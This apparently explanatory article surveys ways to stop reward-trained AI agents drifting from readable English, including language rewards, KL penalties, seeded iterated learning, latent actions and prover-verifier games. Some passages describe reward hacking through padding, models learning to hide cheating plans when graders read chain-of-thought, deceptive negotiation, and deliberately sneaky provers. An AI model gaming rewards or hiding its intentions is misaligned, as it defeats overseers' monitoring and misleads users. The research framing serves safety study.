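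DeepSeek-AI tested the language reward on a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that had learned from the same readable examples as R1 but still mixed languages during reward training. The model's language consistency gradually fell without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and made coding slightly worse. The company accepted this loss because people preferred the more readable text. The similar reward in the Ukrainian experiment also reduced accuracy.

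The experiment covers only one model, and a slight difference in coding could be chance. It also shows that starting with readable examples wasn't enough to keep the language stable, just as a weak KL penalty hadn't been enough for R1-Zero.

A model can also easily increase this reward without making its reasoning clearer. A chain of 80 English and 20 Chinese words scores 0.8. Adding 100 words of English filler raises the score to 0.9, although the Chinese remains and the text is harder to read. DeepSeek-AI doesn't report this behaviour, but anyone using the reward should check for it.

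### Whether developers still use the KL penalty

Recent training recipes differ on whether to include a KL penalty. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) still presents reward minus a KL penalty as the standard objective. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the penalty for tasks with checkable answers but leaves it out of the main results for other tasks. Dymetman cites researchers who want to drop the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of thought.

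If the program adds up the deductions for each token, a longer reply loses more reward for the same average shift in the model's word probabilities. Suppose the shift is slight, with an average divergence of 0.01 per token. Over 10,000 tokens, the deductions total 100β, which at β = 0.01 cancels the whole reward for a correct answer. Over 100 tokens, with the same β, they total only 0.01.

Removing the penalty may make little difference to accuracy. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) describes the penalty as critical for preserving the original model's abilities, but when the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model without it, performance changed relatively little under every method they tried. They measured accuracy and response length, neither of which would reveal a change in the language. A developer can learn from such a result that the penalty isn't needed for accuracy, but not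 whether anything else keeps the text readable.

### The risk in scoring reasoning text

The main objection to putting reasoning text in the reward is that a model can learn to write reasoning that looks right without being candid. OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September 2026 advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. The company measures this during training and before it deploys a model.

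Developers can break such a rule by accident. Some graders in OpenAI's reinforcement learning had access to chains of thought, and the company investigated the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence that this access did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The accident apparently did little harm, but that doesn't show that deliberate, sustained scoring would be safe.

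Developers could answer the objection by scoring readability separately from content. DeepSeek-AI partly did this with R1. It applied its word count to the chain of thought, but its helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so that the score would interfere less with the reasoning. However, its harmlessness model also scored the reasoning, which could have taught R1 to leave out harmful thoughts instead of abandoning them.

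Counting English words separates the language of the chain of thought from its content fairly well. "I will read the hidden answers" and "I will work out the sum" are both entirely English, so they earn the same language reward, which gives the model no direct incentive to hide a plan to cheat. Taken literally, OpenAI's advice might still rule out the word count, because the script that computes it has to read the chain of thought.

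The other terms are harder to separate from content. If the reference model would rarely write "I will read the hidden answers", a KL penalty discourages that sentence even when it accurately describes what the model is about to do. A model that scores readability also processes the content, so the plan described could influence the score for the wording. To test whether a readability term also affects content, researchers could train two copies of a model on tasks where cheating earns a higher reward, one with the term and one without, and compare how often each copy's chain of thought discloses the cheating.

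## Holding meaning in place by changing the partner, the tasks or the trained part

A designer who doesn't want to score the text can keep the task reward and change other parts of the training. The listener can be a frozen model or a person, or several speakers with different tasks can share one listener. The designer can also train what a speaker decides to say without changing how it words the message. A related method adds a reward for text that a weaker reader can check.

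### A partner that doesn't change

Freezing the listener favors English over a private code that would otherwise earn the same reward, because the listener will misinterpret a speaker that uses words in a new way. Facebook researchers did this in 2017, and they also used supervised updates on human dialogues.

This method's weakness is that the speaker learns what works on one particular listener. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, trained a negotiator on Facebook's data using both remedies. Its average score rose from 3.75 to 7.61, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 59% to 86%. But the number of different messages it used across 200 test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. The agent had learned that the frozen partner gave in after several demands for the hat and the ball. The words kept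 their usual meanings, but a person might well have walked away, as people did from Facebook's bots.

A human partner would be harder to exploit in this way. Facebook's 4,086 training negotiations would have cost only about $600 at the basic rate it paid for its human dialogues, but other experiments need far more messages. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained translation agents in rounds of 4,000 steps of 1,024 sentences, so human partners would have had to read about four million messages per round. Experiments with people are also harder to reproduce.

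### Learning briefly from a drifted teacher

Lu and colleagues used the translation game described earlier, from French through English to German. Their method, seeded iterated learning, lets copies of the agents drift and then passes on only part of what the copies have learned:

1. Copy the current speaker and listener. The copies are the teachers, and the originals are the students.
2. Train the teachers together on the task reward for 4,000 steps.
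3. Have the teacher speaker translate French sentences into English, always choosing the most probable next token.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate these translations for 200 steps.
5. Train the student listener for 300 steps to understand the student speaker, then repeat from step 1.

The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. A learner that hears only a limited sample of a language picks up its regular patterns more easily than its oddities. Lu and colleagues hoped that a short period of imitation would pass on the teacher's progress at the task but not its stray words. After most rounds, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

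Each student continues from the previous one. When the researchers instead reset the student to the pretrained model every time, the translation score soon stopped improving.

The table compares the method with freezing the speaker and with supervised practice on human translations. The first two score columns are BLEU. The last is how often a separate network picked the right picture out of 20 using the English message.

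| Training | Final German | English messages | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Both, task objective only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Both, with practice, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 13.6% |
| Both, with practice, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Both, with practice, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5% |
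| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

Freezing the speaker left its English unchanged, but the German score was about 5 points lower than when both agents were trained. Seeded iterated learning achieved the best German score and kept the English score at its original level. Well-tuned practice, with a weight of 1, came within a point of it on German and did slightly better on both measures of the English. When 22 people compared the two methods' English with the French in view, they preferred seeded iterated learning 63% of the time, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance.

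Under seeded iterated learning, the reward still scores drifted language and English equally, so the method works only if the student finds the teacher's drifted habits harder to learn than English. A consistent swap, such as "punk" for "child", could be just as easy to imitate as the correct word. The picture scores show no general loss of meaning, but individual words could still have been swapped.

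The protection also lasts only while the cycle continues. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 steps and switched to ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply each time while the German score kept improving. Even during the cycle, the speaker had trouble with rare words. For a French caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, it wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad".

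*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, reports that supervised practice can collapse late in training and that seeded iterated learning makes the model worse at predicting human text. It combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Several tasks with one listener

If several speakers with different tasks share a listener, a change of meaning that suits one speaker may hurt another. Jacob and colleagues prove that sharing a listener in this way can prevent semantic drift in their game of shapes and buttons. With only one task, a speaker that starts at 0.3 and a listener that starts at 0.6 reverse the meanings of "push red" and "push blue".

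A second task has the opposite rule, so the listener should push blue for a triangle and red for a square. Each task has its own speaker, and both speakers start out saying "push red" for a triangle 30% of the time. In the first task, "push red" is the correct English message for a triangle, so that speaker follows English 30% of the time. In the second task, the correct message is "push blue", which its speaker sends 70% of the time.

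Write F₁ and F₂ for the probabilities that the two speakers follow English, and L for the probability that the listener does. The average expected reward over the two tasks is

½ × [F₁L + (1 − F₁)(1 − L)] + ½ × [F₂L + (1 − F₂)(1 − L)]

In the same units of time as before, training changes the probabilities at these rates:

dF₁/dt = dF₂/dt = ½ × (L − ½)

dL/dt = ½ × (F₁ + F₂ − 1)

At the start, F₁ + F₂ = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, so the listener's rate of change is zero. The first speaker pulls it away from English exactly as hard as the second pulls it towards English. Meanwhile, the listener is above one half, so both speakers move towards English. Their sum then exceeds 1, and the listener follows. Solving the equations gives

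L = ½ + 0.05 × (e^(t/√2) + e^(−t/√2))

until one of the probabilities reaches its limit. Both exponentials are positive, so the listener never falls to one half.

| Time | First speaker | Second speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The speakers' starting value of 0.3 doesn't appear in the equation for L. In general, the listener keeps the English meanings if it starts above one half and the speakers start with the same habit (Proposition 2 of the paper).

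A fully reversed code would still earn the maximum reward in both tasks. The second task changes only which of the two codes training reaches, and it does so because the tasks are exact opposites. Two copies of the same task would give F₁ = F₂ = 0.3, and the meanings would still reverse. They would also reverse if the speakers started at 0.3 and 0.5, because the net pull on the listener would then be away from English. Like Proposition 1, the result covers only agents with one parameter each.

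### The result in a strategy game

Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea with neural networks in MiniRTS, a game in which players build an army and try to destroy the opponent's base. The speaker chooses one of 500 English instructions, such as "attack with dragon", and the listener controls the units. Both first learned from 5,392 games that pairs of humans played against rule-based opponents. They then trained on a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw.

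The researchers created more tasks by changing how effective each type of unit was against the others. Each version of the game had its own speaker, but all versions in a training run shared one listener. They then paired the listeners with a speaker trained only to imitate people, which therefore used the instructions as people do. The table shows the shares of games won under the original rules.

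| Training of the listener | With its own speaker | With the imitation speaker |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One version, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three versions | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three versions, three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because those listeners trained on the same total number of games. The single-version listener won 10 percentage points more often with its own speaker but slightly less often with the imitation speaker, as we would expect if it had learned private meanings. Drift explains only part of the drop in the last column, because the imitation speaker also plays a weaker strategy.

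A direct measure of drift supports this. The researchers told each listener to build a particular type of unit, recorded how often it built a different one, and added up these error probabilities over all unit types. The total was 2.98 for the listener trained on a single version and 1.98 for the shared listener, which had trained on three, so the shared listener still drifted, but less.

The meaning of "swordman" changed more than that of other words. The researchers suggest this happened because spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so a listener that built spearmen when told to build swordmen tended to win more. This misreading increased the reward, unlike the swap in the game of shapes and buttons. Changing the units' strengths can remove such an advantage, provided the new versions of the game favour different units.

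Training on several versions usually also improved play, but not always. In one variant, the shared listener won 79.4% of games, while a listener trained on that variant alone won 82.2%. With three times as much training, the gap grew to about 8 percentage points.

### Training the decision and leaving the wording

Ordinary reward training treats every word as an action, so each update can change the wording as well as the strategy. Zhao and colleagues split their negotiator into two parts. One reads the dialogue and chooses an internal code, called a latent action. The other, the decoder, turns the code into a sentence. Both parts learn from human dialogues, and then the policy gradient updates only the part that chooses the code:

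change in parameters ∝ Σ (return for the turn) × ∇ log π(code | dialogue so far)

The sum is over turns instead of words. In the version that did best on Facebook's task, a code has 10 variables with 20 possible values each, which gives about 10 trillion combinations. Nobody assigns meanings to these values by hand. Because the decoder doesn't change, training can't make it write "ball" where it used to write "hat".

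Zhao and colleagues compared this method with word-level training on the Facebook data. During reward training, the word-level model also received supervised updates, but the latent-action model did not.

| Model | Perplexity | Average points | Different messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reward training | 5.23 | 3.75 | 109 |
| Word-level, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 5 |
| Latent-action, before reward training | 5.35 | 2.65 | 58 |
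| Latent-action, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 202 |

The latent-action model gave up about a third of a point and stayed much closer to human language. It also used more varied tactics, such as asking what the partner wanted. (Another table in the paper gives the word-level model's starting perplexity as 3.23, which would make its drift larger.)

On a second task, giving tourist information, both methods raised the success rate to about 79%. The word-level model learned to string together train numbers and places that the scoring script would count, and its perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11. The latent-action model's perplexity rose only from 4.05 to 5.22, but its BLEU score against human replies fell from 19.1 to 12.8, so freezing the decoder didn't keep its replies the same.

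A frozen decoder can also fail if training selects codes it never learned to handle. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is why continuous codes worked less well than discrete ones.

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already separated strategy from wording, using actions that people can read, such as propose(price=50). A strategy module chooses the action, and a retrieval system finds suitable wording in existing dialogues. The researchers could train the strategy on reward without the language degenerating, and people rated the system's negotiating as more human-like than that of earlier systems. But someone has to write the list of actions, which is practical only in fairly simple domains.

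Meta's Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy against people in 2022, used a similar division on a larger scale. A planning system chose the moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites Cicero as an example of how the approach depends on large amounts of data from human play.

Separating strategy from wording doesn't prevent deception. A negotiator can still choose to feign interest, and a good decoder will express that false interest in fluent English. Whole sentences can also acquire new meanings if the listener is learning too. In MiniRTS, the speaker could send only well-formed human instructions, but their meanings still drifted.

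### Rewarding text that a weaker reader can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. This method does change the reward, because two solutions with the same right answer earn different rewards if the verifier rates one as more convincing.

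The researchers first trained a prover that was rewarded only for correct answers, with a small KL penalty. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

A reward based on the verifier alone would encourage the prover to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore gave the prover two roles. It earned reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, so that it would learn to catch their mistakes.

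To calculate the reward, the program subtracts the average verifier score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets −1. Above the average, the reward is the remaining score if the answer suits the prover's role, and minus that score if it doesn't. For example, a helpful prover might write four solutions with an average score of 0.5:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward |
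|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but unclear | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −2.5 | −1 |

The unclear correct solution earns less than the fairly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because training went worse with one that put correctness first. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles under the correctness-first reward, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

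By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than that model. But it solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy the researchers call the legibility tax. They add that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

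Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were illegible. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to follow. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

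The method also needs problems with known answers, and the experiment covered only one set of school maths problems. The training produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. In a pilot study, people found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot after later rounds, although the researchers warn that this study had design flaws.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to be legible could lead a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's later advice about graders reflects the same concern. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using a second model to rewrite the reasoning for readers. Kim and Lee (2026) take this approach in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver for accuracy, then freeze it and train a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. This is meant to preserve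 the solver's accuracy, and it puts no pressure on the solver's own reasoning to be legible. However, a clear translation can show that an answer is right without showing how the solver reached it.

### Changing the instructions instead of the model

Developers can also improve communication without changing any parameters. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to drive simulated cars that exchange messages in English. After a failure caused by poor cooperation, the agents discuss what went wrong and write a strategy, which the program adds to their prompts for later attempts. The underlying model keeps its pretrained English, so the agents have a shared language that reward training can't alter.

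Agents that could send messages succeeded in 4% to 47% of attempts without this practice, depending on the traffic situation, and in 81% to 96% with it. The agents had trouble with one another's longer messages and settled on short ones such as "hold" and "go".

Cui and colleagues describe the messages as understandable to people, but they didn't test this with drivers, and the method doesn't reward agents for being understood by a human reader. A driver who reads "Hold" without having seen the agents' strategy might not know which car should hold or for how long. The strategy is also in English, though, so a developer can read what the agents have agreed.

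### Choosing among the remedies

Recent work has tried three of these methods on large language models: rewards based on a weaker reader, separate translators, and changes to the prompt. The evidence for seeded iterated learning, shared listeners and latent actions comes from small networks trained between 2019 and 2021, so it is uncertain whether these methods would benefit current agents. A developer who can access a model only through another company's interface can still change the prompt.

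| Remedy | Drift it helps prevent | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen listener | Semantic, and structural if the listener needs normal grammar | The speaker exploits the listener's quirks | The listener can't improve |
| Human partner | Semantic and structural | People may adapt to odd messages | Slow and expensive at scale |
| Frozen speaker | Structural and semantic | The listener may read new meanings into ordinary messages | Lower task score |
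| Seeded iterated learning | Structural, and much semantic drift | Rare words drift, and drift returns when the method stops | Repeated rounds of copying and imitation |
| Several tasks, shared listener | Semantic | Grammar can change unless the messages come from a fixed list | Suitable tasks and a speaker for each |
| Reward training for decisions only | Mainly structural | Misleading messages, and new meanings for whole sentences | A separate decoder, and sometimes a slightly lower score |
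| Reward for a weaker reader's success | Structural, and semantic where it prevents checking | Convincing mistakes | Lower accuracy, known answers and repeated verifier training |
| Separate translator | Structural, in the text people read | The translation may not reflect the solver's reasoning | A second model to train and run |
| Strategy notes in the prompt | Structural and semantic drift from changes to the parameters | Short messages with special meanings | Practice runs and longer prompts |
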